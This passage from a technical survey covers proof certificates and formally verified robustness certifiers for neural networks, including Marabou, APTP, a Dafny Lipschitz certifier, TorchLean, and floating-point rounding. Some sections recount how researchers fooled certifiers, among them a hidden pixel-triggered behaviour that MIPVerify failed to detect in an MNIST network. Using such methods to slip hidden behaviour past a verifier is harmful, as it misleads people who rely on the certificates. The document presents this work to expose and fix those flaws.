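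Isac and colleagues give a longer example with two ReLU neurons in sequence. The inputs are x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first neuron receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs f₁, and the second receives b₂ = −2f₁ and outputs f₂, which is also the network's output. The question is whether this output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Marabou's proof tree has three leaves:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Contradiction |
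|---|---|---|
| inactive | not split | b₁ ≤ 0, but x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 |
| active | inactive | f₂ = 0, but f₂ ≥ 0.25 |
| active | active | b₂ ≥ 0, but −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −2 |

The last leaf combines three of the network's equations, with multipliers −2, 1 and −2. The same property can have many proof trees. Here, b₁ is always at least 1, so a certifier that derived this bound could have skipped the first split.

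In a real search, Marabou may tighten the variables' bounds thousands of times. Many of these tighter bounds contribute nothing to the final contradiction, so storing a separate proof for each would waste memory. Isac and colleagues store one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector records how to derive the bound directly from the original problem's bounds and the case splits. When Marabou finds a tighter bound, it replaces that bound's vector. With n variables and m equations, storage grows only in proportion to n × m.

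Some bounds follow from the ReLU function itself, and no combination of equations can justify them. For example, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5. The certificate records such a step as a lemma, with a vector that proves f ≤ 5 and the name of the rule that gives b ≤ 5. The checker allows only a fixed list of rules. A false rule on this list would be as harmful as an unsound abstract transformer, because the checker would accept every proof that used it.

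The checker first confirms that the root of the certificate's tree matches the original problem. It then confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and that each leaf contains a contradiction. It doesn't choose splits or search for a solution. It also uses no division, which makes its arithmetic less prone to numerical errors.

### What Marabou's checker rejected

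Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They ran Marabou on 45 networks with four properties each, 180 problems in all, and it reported a proof for 113 of them. The proof trees had more than 1.46 million leaves in total, and the checker rejected 77 of those leaves.

The checker rejected about one leaf in 19,000, but a proof is valid only if all its leaves are. It accepted every leaf for 97 of the 113 problems. Most of the other 16 proofs (about one in seven) had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many.

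Isac and colleagues passed the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver that avoids rounding errors. It confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none had a solution. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but its certificates were faulty, probably because of rounding. A rejected certificate isn't evidence that the property is false. The researchers propose using the fast certifier for most of the work and a slower, more precise solver for the leaves that fail.

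Producing the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking them took less time than solving the problems, "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean two-thirds of the solving time or one-third.

This low overhead applies to a restricted version of Marabou. Isac and colleagues switched off several of its techniques for tightening bounds because they could not yet produce proofs for them. Marabou also simplified each problem before recording the proof, so the certificates did not cover this simplification. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) reports that certificates in the later version still work with only some of the tool's features.

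### A checker proved correct in Imandra

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses ordinary rounded arithmetic, and nobody had proved it correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presented a replacement with a formal proof that it is correct. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so the researchers could prove theorems about the same code they run. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

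The main theorem is that if the checker accepts a proof tree for a problem, the problem has no solution. Its proof starts with single leaves, then extends the result to the whole tree by induction.

For a leaf, the researchers needed to prove only the easy direction of Farkas' lemma, that a valid list of multipliers rules out a solution. The other direction, that such a list exists when there is no solution, matters to a certifier producing a proof but not to a checker that already has one. The Imandra proof of the easy direction and its supporting lemmas still runs to nearly 200 lines.

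The soundness proof for a split has to show that the two branches together cover every solution. Some splits divide a single variable's range at a number k, and these cover every solution because any value is either at most k or at least k. Other splits separate the two cases of a ReLU. For a ReLU with input b and output f, Marabou adds a variable aux = f − b. The inactive branch requires b ≤ 0 and f = 0, and the active branch requires b ≥ 0 and aux = 0. Every solution satisfies the conditions of at least one branch, so if neither branch has a solution, the original problem has none.

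For the active branch, the paper's statement of this lemma mistakenly sets the upper bound of b to 0 instead of the lower bound. This would make the lemma false whenever b is positive. The misprint could have undermined a proof on paper, but it does no harm here because the theorem is about the code, and the printed code sets the correct bound.

The theorem applies to the problem Marabou gives the checker, a set of equations, bounds and ReLU constraints, but it does not show that this problem correctly represents the network. For example, the starting bounds for hidden neurons come from passing the input bounds through the network. If a bug made one of these bounds too tight, the problem might have no solution even though the network has a counterexample. The theorem would still be true, but the answer about the network would be wrong. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend the guarantee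 to the specification a user writes.

The researchers tested the checker on two sets of small networks, one for predicting collisions between vehicles (137 ReLU neurons) and one for steering a robot (32 ReLU neurons). Marabou produced 506 proofs, and the researchers checked the 456 smaller than 5 MB. Both checkers accepted all 456. The table gives the average time per problem in seconds.

| Networks | Proofs checked | Marabou's search | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
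|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision prediction | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The Imandra checker was roughly 900 to 8,000 times slower than the C++ one, and took more than four times as long as the original search. Desmartin and colleagues suspect that the main causes are exact arithmetic and lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. They expect better data structures to speed up the checker considerably. A 25-second wait is acceptable for a safety-critical network certified only once, but these times come from small networks and exclude the largest proofs.

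The researchers also switched off the ReLU lemmas in Marabou for this test. They had implemented these lemmas in the Imandra checker but had not yet proved them sound. The proved version of the checker therefore does not yet support the lemmas, which the researchers describe as key to handling larger problems.

### A shared format for several certifiers

Marabou's certificates record the steps of its own search. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) presents a format that different tools can use. Many leading certifiers, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, use branch and bound. They split the problem by whether neurons are active, then compute bounds or solve linear problems in each branch. Their methods for ruling out a branch differ, but each tool can list the branches it ruled out.

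The format, APTP (activation pattern tree proofs), contains only this list and the property. It leaves out the network's weights, which the checker reads from the original network file, and the reasoning that ruled out each branch. In Duong and colleagues' example, a network with four hidden neurons has the following branches:

- neuron 4 is inactive
- neuron 4 is active and neuron 2 is inactive
- neurons 4, 2 and 1 are active
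- neurons 4 and 2 are active and neuron 1 is inactive

Together, the branches cover all 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons. The first branch covers eight of them, because the other three neurons can each be active or inactive in it.

For the single neuron with x in [−1, 1], an APTP certificate would list the active and inactive cases but not the multipliers that prove the contradictions, so the checker has to find each contradiction itself. It first confirms that the branches form a complete tree. It then translates each branch, together with the network and the property, into a problem for Gurobi, the optimisation program that Marabou also uses. The checker accepts the proof if Gurobi finds that no branch has a solution.

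This design makes certificates short and easy to produce, but the checker repeats much of the certifier's work. If a branch leaves many neurons undecided, Gurobi may need to search through their cases too. In principle, a certificate with no splits could be valid if Gurobi could solve the entire problem. The listed splits mainly break the problem into pieces that Gurobi can handle.

The guarantee therefore depends on Gurobi. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* acknowledges this and suggests using several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them. The checker is about 800 lines of Python, excluding Gurobi, compared with around 20,000 for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. The paper proves that the checker's algorithm is correct, assuming the solver is. The researchers checked the Python code with CrossHair, a tool that explores possible paths through a program, but only to a limited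 depth. This gives weaker assurance than the Imandra theorem, which covers the code itself.

### How many answers it can check

Duong and colleagues tested the format on 400 true robustness properties, 25 for each of 16 ReLU networks. Half the networks were fully connected and half were convolutional. They had 64 to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million weights and biases. Searching, producing the certificate and checking it had to take no more than 1,000 seconds in total.

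| | Fully connected (200) | Convolutional (200) | Total (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT with the APTP checker | 186 | 177 | 363 |
| Marabou with its own checker | 69 | 1 | 70 |

These figures depend on the certifiers as well as the checkers. Marabou may have been too slow to find many of the proofs that its checker would have checked.

A fairer comparison uses 54 problems that Marabou did solve. The researchers extracted APTP certificates from Marabou's proofs and ran both checkers. The longest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 with the APTP checker. The slides also list a mean of 4 seconds and a median of 204 for Marabou's checker, but a median of 204 would require a mean of at least 102, so the two columns are probably swapped. If so, most of the problems were easy for both checkers, and the large difference came from the hard ones.

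Solving each branch again can be faster than checking a ready-made contradiction, perhaps partly because the APTP checker can shorten the proof. It first tests the branch above a split, and if Gurobi can rule that branch out, it skips everything below. It also runs checks in parallel and removes the case distinction for neurons that never change state.

The checker confirmed between 93.7% and 99.4% of the certificates from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each run in two configurations. The rest probably timed out, since the paper attributes the difficulty to large trees and complicated branches.

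Of the two certifiers, NeuralSAT left fewer but harder problems for the checker. Proofs from its best configuration had medians of 36 branches and 545 neurons that could be either active or inactive, compared with 180 branches and 179 such neurons for α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues suggest that developers could use the fastest settings while they work on a network, then switch to settings that produce easily checked proofs for the final version.

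The checker supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The researchers left out residual networks, which they think would only take more code to support. They also left out the ACAS Xu benchmark, on which Isac and colleagues had tested Marabou, because certifiers can solve its problems without splitting on neurons.

### Making proofs smaller

Each split on a neuron can double the number of branches, so the size of a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 32 ReLU neurons has more than four billion combinations of active and inactive neurons. Certifiers normally rule out most of these in large groups, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks.

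Many of the facts recorded in proofs like Marabou's are unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026; first published November 2025) presents a method for removing them. The method starts from the final contradictions, traces which facts each one used, and removes any lemma that contributed to none of them. For example, it removes a bound on b that the certifier derived from f ≤ 5 if the contradictions below that bound use only bounds on other neurons.

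The method then uses one of two procedures to look for remaining nonessential dependencies. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that the best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to the original search time. The extra time is worthwhile if someone needs to store the proof or check it many times, but it may exceed the time saved in a single check with a fast checker. Minimization would save more time with the Imandra checker, because its checking takes longer than the search.

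Removing a lemma cannot make the checker accept a false answer, because the checker still has to find a contradiction at every leaf. If the minimisation program removed a lemma the proof needs, the checker would reject the proof, so nobody needs to prove the minimisation program correct.

Another way to shorten proofs is to make the network smaller first. Some certifiers merge or simplify neurons to create an abstract network, then prove the property for that network. Because the simplification might be wrong, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* proposes a second certificate showing that the abstract network over-approximates the original. The paper presents this as preliminary work.

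Certificates can also help the search that produces them. A contradiction often depends on only a few of the splits that led to it. If a certifier identifies them, it can avoid the same combination elsewhere in the tree. SAT solvers, which decide whether logical formulas have a solution, rely heavily on this technique. In 2022, Isac and colleagues proposed using Marabou's vectors for it, and *PICID* (2025) develops the idea for neural networks. If the technique saves enough time, developers would have a reason to produce certificates even when nobody asks for them.

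### What a checked proof covers

An accepted certificate covers only one property of one network over one region. That result holds even if the certifier is unsound, as long as the checker is correct and was given the right problem.

A certificate for one answer is no evidence that the certifier's next answer will be right. Checking every certificate would protect a user from an error such as a wrong sign, because the checker would reject the first false proof. A user who checked only a sample would still have to rely on the certifier for the answers left unchecked.

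This protection covers only operations that both the certifier and the checker support. It therefore excludes the tanh networks and vision transformers on which Marabou issued false proofs. Certifiers usually over-approximate tanh and the exponentials in transformers, and Marabou does not produce certificates for such steps. Requiring certificates would have prevented these false proofs, but also any correct ones for the same networks. The APTP checker doesn't support these functions either.

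The average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA is a more promising case for these checkers, because average pooling is affine and fits into the linear equations they use. An APTP checker extended to such layers would build its own equations from the network file. In a region with a planted counterexample, at least one branch would have a solution, and Gurobi should find it. But this would work only if the checker's code moved the pooling window by the correct distance.

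## Certifiers whose own code is proved correct

The theorem about Desmartin and colleagues' Imandra checker applies to the code that runs. A developer can try to prove the code of an entire certifier correct in the same way, so that its answers need no separate check. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes such a certifier, written in the language Dafny. The proof was manageable because the certifier's method is much simpler than DeepPoly's.

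### The program and the proof in one text

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. Next to each method, the programmer writes what the method requires of its inputs and what it ensures about its result. Dafny then uses an SMT solver to try to prove that the code always meets this specification. If the proof fails, Dafny reports an error, much as an ordinary compiler does for a type mismatch. If it succeeds, Dafny compiles the same code into an executable program.

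The certifier's square-root routine is a small example. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
method SqrtUpperBound(x: real) returns (r: real)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures Sqrt(x) <= r
{
  if x = 0 { return 0 }
  r := if x < 1 then 1 else x
  while (r is not yet precise enough)
    invariant Sqrt(x) <= r
  { r := (r + x/r) / 2 }
}
```

Sqrt stands for the exact square root. Dafny knows it only by its definition, as the nonnegative number whose square is x, and never computes it. The loop computes an approximation r by an ancient procedure, Heron's method. As in ProveSound, the invariant must be true before the loop starts and remain true after each round. It does, because

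(r + x/r)/2 − √x = (r − √x)²/(2r),

which is never negative. For x = 2, r takes the values 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all slightly above the true root of 1.41421. If the programmer typed a minus instead of the plus, the second value would be 0.5, and Dafny would reject the program.

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants. The user writes the proof step by step, with some automatic help, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Lean is also a programming language. Isabelle can translate functions defined in it into languages such as OCaml, Haskell and Scala. *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) describes the mechanism that does this as a thin rewriting layer.

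Dafny compiles the same code it verifies, so a programmer can't introduce a mistake between the two steps. ProveSound instead proves rules in a ConstraintFlow specification, which Singh and colleagues wrote separately from the libraries people run. The definitions in the Dafny code still have to be right, because if the programmer defined robustness wrongly, Dafny would prove that the code meets the wrong definition.

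### Certifying with a Lipschitz bound

Tobler and colleagues adapted a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021 together with a way of training networks to suit it. The method doesn't carry bounds for each input region through the network. It computes once, for the whole network, how fast the difference between two outputs can change when the input moves. This number is called a Lipschitz bound. For classes k and j, the bound L satisfies

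|(Nₖ(x) − Nⱼ(x)) − (Nₖ(y) − Nⱼ(y))| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

Here ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so ε limits the change to the image as a whole. With ε = 0.3, for example, if all 784 pixels of an MNIST image change by the same amount, each can change by at most about 0.011.

If the input moves by at most ε, the margin of class k over class j falls by at most ε·L. The certifier therefore certifies an input x₀ if

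Nₖ(x₀) − Nⱼ(x₀) > ε · L for every other class j, with the L that belongs to k and j.

To find L, the certifier uses the operator norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. If a hidden layer's input moves by some distance, its output moves by at most that distance times the norm, even after ReLU, which never moves two values further apart. The output of the last hidden layer therefore moves by at most the distance the network's input moved times the product of the hidden layers' norms. In the output layer, only the difference between the weights for class k and those for class j affects the margin, so the certifier multiplies the product by the length of that difference.

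For example, suppose a network with two inputs outputs ReLU(2x₁) for class A and ReLU(x₂) for class B. Its hidden layer lengthens a vector by at most a factor of 2. The output weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference (1, −1) has length √2, so L = 2 × √2 ≈ 2.83. At the input (2, 1), the outputs are 4 and 1, so the margin is 3.

- For ε = 1, the margin can fall by at most 2.83, so the certifier certifies the input.
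- For ε = 1.5, the limit is 4.24 and the certifier refuses. This is right, because at (0.7, 1.7), a distance of 1.48 away, the outputs are 1.4 and 1.7.
- For ε = 1.2, the limit is 3.39 and the certifier refuses again, although the nearest tie between the classes is 1.34 away.

The method is therefore sound but not complete. Because L has to hold everywhere, the method also can't use a smaller L near inputs where the network changes more slowly.

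### Why power iteration is unsafe

The operator norm of a large matrix M has to be approximated iteratively. Leino and colleagues used power iteration, the usual method. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. This turns v towards the direction that M lengthens most. The estimate of the norm is then ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

That ratio is the factor by which M lengthens one vector. The norm is the largest such factor over all vectors, so the estimate is at most the norm. If the estimate is too low, L is too small, and the certifier underestimates how far the margin can fall.

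Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, a 2023 method that approaches the norm from above. Each round replaces the current matrix M with MᵀM. After the last round, the method computes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its operator norm, and the operator norm of MᵀM is the square of M's. After n rounds, taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times therefore gives an upper bound on the operator norm of the original matrix.

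The table compares the two methods on the example's hidden layer, whose norm is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (0.1, 1).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 2.000002 |

A certifier that stopped power iteration after one round would get L = 1.68. For ε = 1.5, it would conclude that the margin of 3 can fall by at most 2.52, and would certify a region that contains a counterexample. If it started from the vector (0, 1), its estimate would stay at 1 no matter how many rounds it ran. A random start is very unlikely to point in exactly such a direction, but any start can leave the estimate too low when the program stops. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the bound looser, so the certifier may issue fewer certificates, but none will be false as a result.

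The entries of MᵀM grow quickly, so the verified program divides the matrix by an upper bound r on its Frobenius norm after each round and cuts the entries off after 16 decimal places. Cutting could make the final bound too low. The program therefore keeps track of E, the part it cut off. If M′ is the matrix it keeps, then

‖M‖ ≤ √(r · (‖M′‖ + ‖E‖)).

It applies this formula once for each round, working backwards, and uses the square-root routine above. Every approximation in the program therefore errs upwards.

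### Flaws in the unverified certifier

While designing their version, Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make Leino and colleagues' program issue false certificates. They reported the two that are programming errors to its developers.

The first error is in power iteration. The program rescales the vector to length 1 after each round, and to avoid dividing by zero it adds 0.000000001 to the length before dividing. When the weights are small, the true length can be much smaller than the added amount, and the program then underestimates the norm. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, it returned 0.0000094.

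To exploit this, the researchers trained an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Without rounding, this doesn't change a ReLU network's outputs. But the program now reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at ε = 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

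The second error is in the final comparison, where the program should compare the winning class with every other class. To exclude the winner, it skips every class whose output equals the highest one, including any class tied with the winner. If all outputs are equal, nothing remains to compare, and the program certifies the input for every ε. Such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes, so even a tiny change can alter the answer. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by searching for an input that makes all outputs zero, and the researchers confirmed this on networks for three image datasets.

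The third flaw comes from rounding. For extremely small weights, the program computed Lipschitz bounds of zero and then certified everything. The Dafny certifier calculates with exact fractions, which rules this out in its own arithmetic. For a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸, it returned a bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹². This bound is safe, though it is far larger than the true value because the square-root routine stops once its steps are small enough.

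Ordinary testing would probably have missed all three flaws, since triggering them takes unusual weights or a deliberately chosen input. They matter most when someone downloads a network from a stranger, or when an attacker can choose the inputs.

### What Dafny proved

The proof has two parts, one for each stage of the program. Dafny proved that every number the first stage returns is a true Lipschitz bound for the given network and pair of classes. It also proved that if the second stage answers "certified" for an output and an ε, every input that produces that output is robust at distance ε, provided the Lipschitz bounds are true. The second stage needs the network's output but not the image.

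The theorem allows any number of layers of any width, whereas ProveSound's queries have a maximum width. The theorem applies only to networks of fully connected ReLU layers without biases, and it treats the network as a function on real numbers.

Tobler and colleagues gave Dafny three facts as axioms instead of proving them. Two underlie Gram iteration, and the third is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which they needed for the output layer. All three are standard results in linear algebra, so the main risk is an error in writing them down, because Dafny would accept a misstated axiom and use it in later proofs.

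### The networks and running times

The researchers trained three networks with Leino and colleagues' method, which rewards small Lipschitz bounds, and ran the certifier on a 2021 laptop. "Certified" is the share of the 10,000 test images that the certifier found robust, and the last column includes only those that the network also classified correctly.

| Images | Hidden neurons | ε | Time for Lipschitz bounds | Accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct |
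|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,024 | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 1,664 | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 1,536 | 0.141 | 19 hours | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% |

Once it has the Lipschitz bounds, the certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per image, whatever the size of the network. Tobler and colleagues compare this with 10 milliseconds to 7.3 seconds for other methods on similar networks. But computing the bounds for CIFAR-10 takes 19 hours, which adds almost 7 seconds per image when spread over 10,000 images. The approach therefore best suits networks that stay in use for a long time.

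Soundness reduced precision very little. On MNIST, the unverified program certified 95.76% of the images, two images more than the verified one. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 30 images. Attacks on the MNIST network showed that at most 97.46% of the images could be robust, so the verified program's result is within two percentage points of the maximum.

The restriction to simple networks lowers certified accuracy far more. For CIFAR-10, the best result from an unverified certifier at the same ε is 78.1% of images certified and correctly classified, more than twice the verified figure, but it comes from a more advanced type of network. Tobler and colleagues suggest that fully connected ReLU networks may not be able to be both accurate and robust on these images. The certifier would also be of little use for most networks trained in the ordinary way, because the product of their norms tends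 to be large.

### Bound propagation in Lean

A Lipschitz certifier needs only a few short routines. The methods that win competitions propagate interval or linear bounds through many kinds of layer, so there is more to prove. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) formalises part of this bound propagation in Lean. Huan Zhang, who co-wrote the paper, also works on α,β-CROWN.

In TorchLean, the user defines a network in Lean much as in PyTorch, a widely used library for training networks. The system turns the definition into a graph of operations, each with an exact mathematical meaning. Programs that run the network, compute its gradients or bound its outputs all work on this graph. A theorem about bounds is therefore stated in terms of each operation's definition, including details such as how tensors line up. A bounding rule that moved a pooling window by the wrong distance could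 not be proved correct.

The strongest results are about interval bounds. George and colleagues prove that if each input lies in its interval, the value of every node lies in the interval that the Lean function computes for it. The proof is an induction over the graph and covers a fixed set of operations. A companion theorem covers intervals from any source, if each one follows from the previous ones by the proved rules.

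George and colleagues prove only some of the per-operation rules for CROWN-style linear bounds, including the one for the lines that enclose ReLU. They have not rebuilt α,β-CROWN's tuning and splitting in Lean, but TorchLean can read bounds from an outside program and recompute them node by node, much like the proof checkers described earlier.

The researchers tried the system on 30 properties of fully connected MNIST networks in the competition's format:

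| Method | Where it ran | Properties proved | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Lean | 0 | 6.1 |
| Linear bounds | Lean | 6 | 22.6 |
| Linear bounds with imported slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.2 |
| α-CROWN | outside program, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.4 |
| α-CROWN | outside program, graphics processor | 13 | 7.7 |

The method with the most complete proof did not prove any properties here. The unverified program proved 13, more than twice as many as the best Lean run, and took less time. Those 13 results would count as checked only after Lean had recomputed the bounds.

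George and colleagues call the Lean rows "Lean-verified", but the theorems cover only the mathematical rules, not the rounding in the program that produced the table. For speed, these runs used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about. A Python script that nobody has proved correct converted the competition's files into TorchLean's format.

TorchLean also includes an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic about which Lean can prove theorems, but it is very slow. In one step of a search for a neural controller, the Python version took 0.015 seconds and the version using this model took 1,212 seconds, about 80,000 times as long. At that speed, bounding even a modest network would be impractical. The Dafny certifier runs the exact arithmetic that its theorem describes, so there is no gap between what is proved and what is executed, but it takes hours to run.

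Some of the groundwork exists in other proof assistants. George and colleagues mention Isabelle tools by Brucker and Stell for importing networks and proving properties of them, and a verified converter from 2025 that brings networks into Rocq. A similar converter could replace a script like TorchLean's, which currently converts the network file for use in the proof.

### The cost of proving and changing code

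Tobler and colleagues cite an operating system kernel that took about ten times as much effort to verify as to write. They don't report how long their own proof took. At a similar ratio, verifying a tool like α,β-CROWN would be a very large project, and because its developers keep revising it, parts of the proof would be out of date before it was finished.

Dafny checks each method using only the specifications of the methods it calls, which limits how much of a proof a change affects. If Gram iteration were replaced with a faster procedure that still ensured an upper bound on the norm, the proof of the final comparison would remain valid, and only the new procedure would need a proof. Tobler and colleagues relied on this when they wrote an optimised routine for computing MᵀM, whose specification requires it to return the same matrix as the slow textbook definition.

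However, even a small improvement can require additional mathematics in the proof. The CIFAR-10 run probably took so long because MᵀM has one row and one column for each of the 3,072 inputs. Starting with MMᵀ would give a matrix of only 512 by 512 for the first layer. But the proof would then also need the fact that transposing a matrix leaves its norm unchanged, which a programmer working without a verifier could take for granted.

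Adding biases should be easier, and Tobler and colleagues expect it to be straightforward. A bias shifts the outputs for x and y by the same amount before ReLU, so it cancels when the proof compares them, and the Lipschitz bounds stay the same. They would still have to change the definition of the network and repair the lemmas that depend on it. Convolutional layers would need more work, including a new way to bound the norm.

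A checker proved correct would avoid most of this revision. The developers of α,β-CROWN could change their search freely, and the proof would need to change only when the checker had to accept a new kind of step.

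## Rounding error and the deployed network

ProveSound's proofs and the theorems about the Imandra checker and the Dafny certifier apply to real-number arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation. A network's output can therefore differ from what it would be without rounding.

### How floating-point arithmetic rounds

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, has 24 such digits, and double precision has 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2^24, which is 16,777,216, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. If a program adds 1 to 2^24, the exact sum lies halfway between these two numbers, and the usual rule rounds it back to 2^24. Calculated from left to right,

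2^24 + 1 − 2^24

is therefore 0 in single precision. In double precision it is 1, which is correct.

The order of operations can also change the result. If the subtraction comes first, single precision gives the right answer, because 2^24 − 2^24 is exactly 0 and 0 + 1 is 1. A program that adds a thousand ones to 2^24 one at a time gets 2^24, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If it adds the ones together first, it gets the correct total of 16,778,216. Most of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order on different machines.

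These errors are usually tiny. For a sum of n products, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard bound. Apart from a minute extra term for numbers close to zero, the error is at most

((1 + u)^n − 1) × (the sum of the products' absolute values),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision. For 784 products, the first factor is about 0.005%. The error becomes serious when large terms cancel and leave a small result, as in the example with 2^24.

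### Rounding in the certifier and in the network

Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. First, if the certifier doesn't account for its own rounding errors, its bounds may be wrong even for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic. For example, it might compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 as 0 and report that a neuron never exceeds 0, although its true value is 1.

The bounds can also be right for the full-precision model but wrong for the deployed network. The certifier then correctly reports that the neuron's value is 1 in the full-precision model, but the deployed network computes 0.

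### False certificates from MIPVerify

The early experiments on this problem used MIPVerify, a complete certifier that turns the network and the property into an optimisation problem. An external solver such as Gurobi then searches for the smallest margin in the region. These solvers use floating-point arithmetic and give no firm guarantee about their rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false certificates on networks trained by standard methods to resist attacks. They chose 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, aiming for a point where dimming it by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail. They then made tiny random changes to the pixels of an input in the region where the margin was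 close to its minimum, looking for a version that the running network misclassified.

PyTorch can compute a convolutional layer in several ways, and the researchers tried five of them. The table shows how many of the 32 certificates they refuted in each case.

| How PyTorch computes the convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
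| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The experiment produced counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of them. MIPVerify's result for an image was the same whichever method PyTorch used, so the high Winograd count points to rounding in the network as a cause. The experiment doesn't show how much the solver's rounding contributed.

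Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, which uses linear bounds like DeepPoly's. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Because its bounds are loose, it certifies an image only if the true margin is well above zero, and ordinary rounding errors are too small to bring that margin down to zero. Jia and Rinard could mislead CROWN only with a network they designed for the purpose.

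*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) isolated the rounding inside the certifier. It built small networks in which one neuron computes ω − ω + 1 for some inputs, with ω at least 2^54. The networks add the 1 last and get the correct value, 1. The solver may add the terms in a different order. If it adds the 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding, even in double precision, and the result is 0. MIPVerify then treats the neuron as always 0 and reports that no counterexample exists.

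The researchers tested MIPVerify under 8,500 combinations of settings with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and it gave the wrong answer every time. They then used the same effect to hide a behaviour in an MNIST network, so that slightly brightening one corner pixel changed the label. MIPVerify reported an error rate under attack of 4.38%, the same as for the original network, when the true rate was 100%.

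Zombori and colleagues found a simple defence against this particular attack. They changed every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value, which left the network's accuracy at 98.11%. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder is far larger than 1, so the result no longer depends on whether rounding loses the 1. This permanently disables the hidden behaviour in about half the cases. In a case where the behaviour survived, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. The researchers expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

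### Outward rounding

The standard remedy for rounding error inside a certifier is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, the bounds for 2^24 + 1 are 2^24 and 2^24 + 2. Subtracting 2^24 gives the interval [0, 2], which contains the correct answer, 1.

Linear bounds need extra care because an error in a coefficient moves the line by an amount that depends on the neuron's value. A certifier can allow for this by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient. According to Jia and Rinard, DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for rounding in this way, provided the network computes its layers as plain sums of products. Most other certifiers of this type did not consider rounding at the time. Certifiers like MIPVerify could use optimisation solvers that round outward or compute with exact fractions, but these solvers had limited performance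 and nobody had yet applied them to neural networks.

ProveSound cannot show that a certifier rounds outward, because its specifications contain no rounding.

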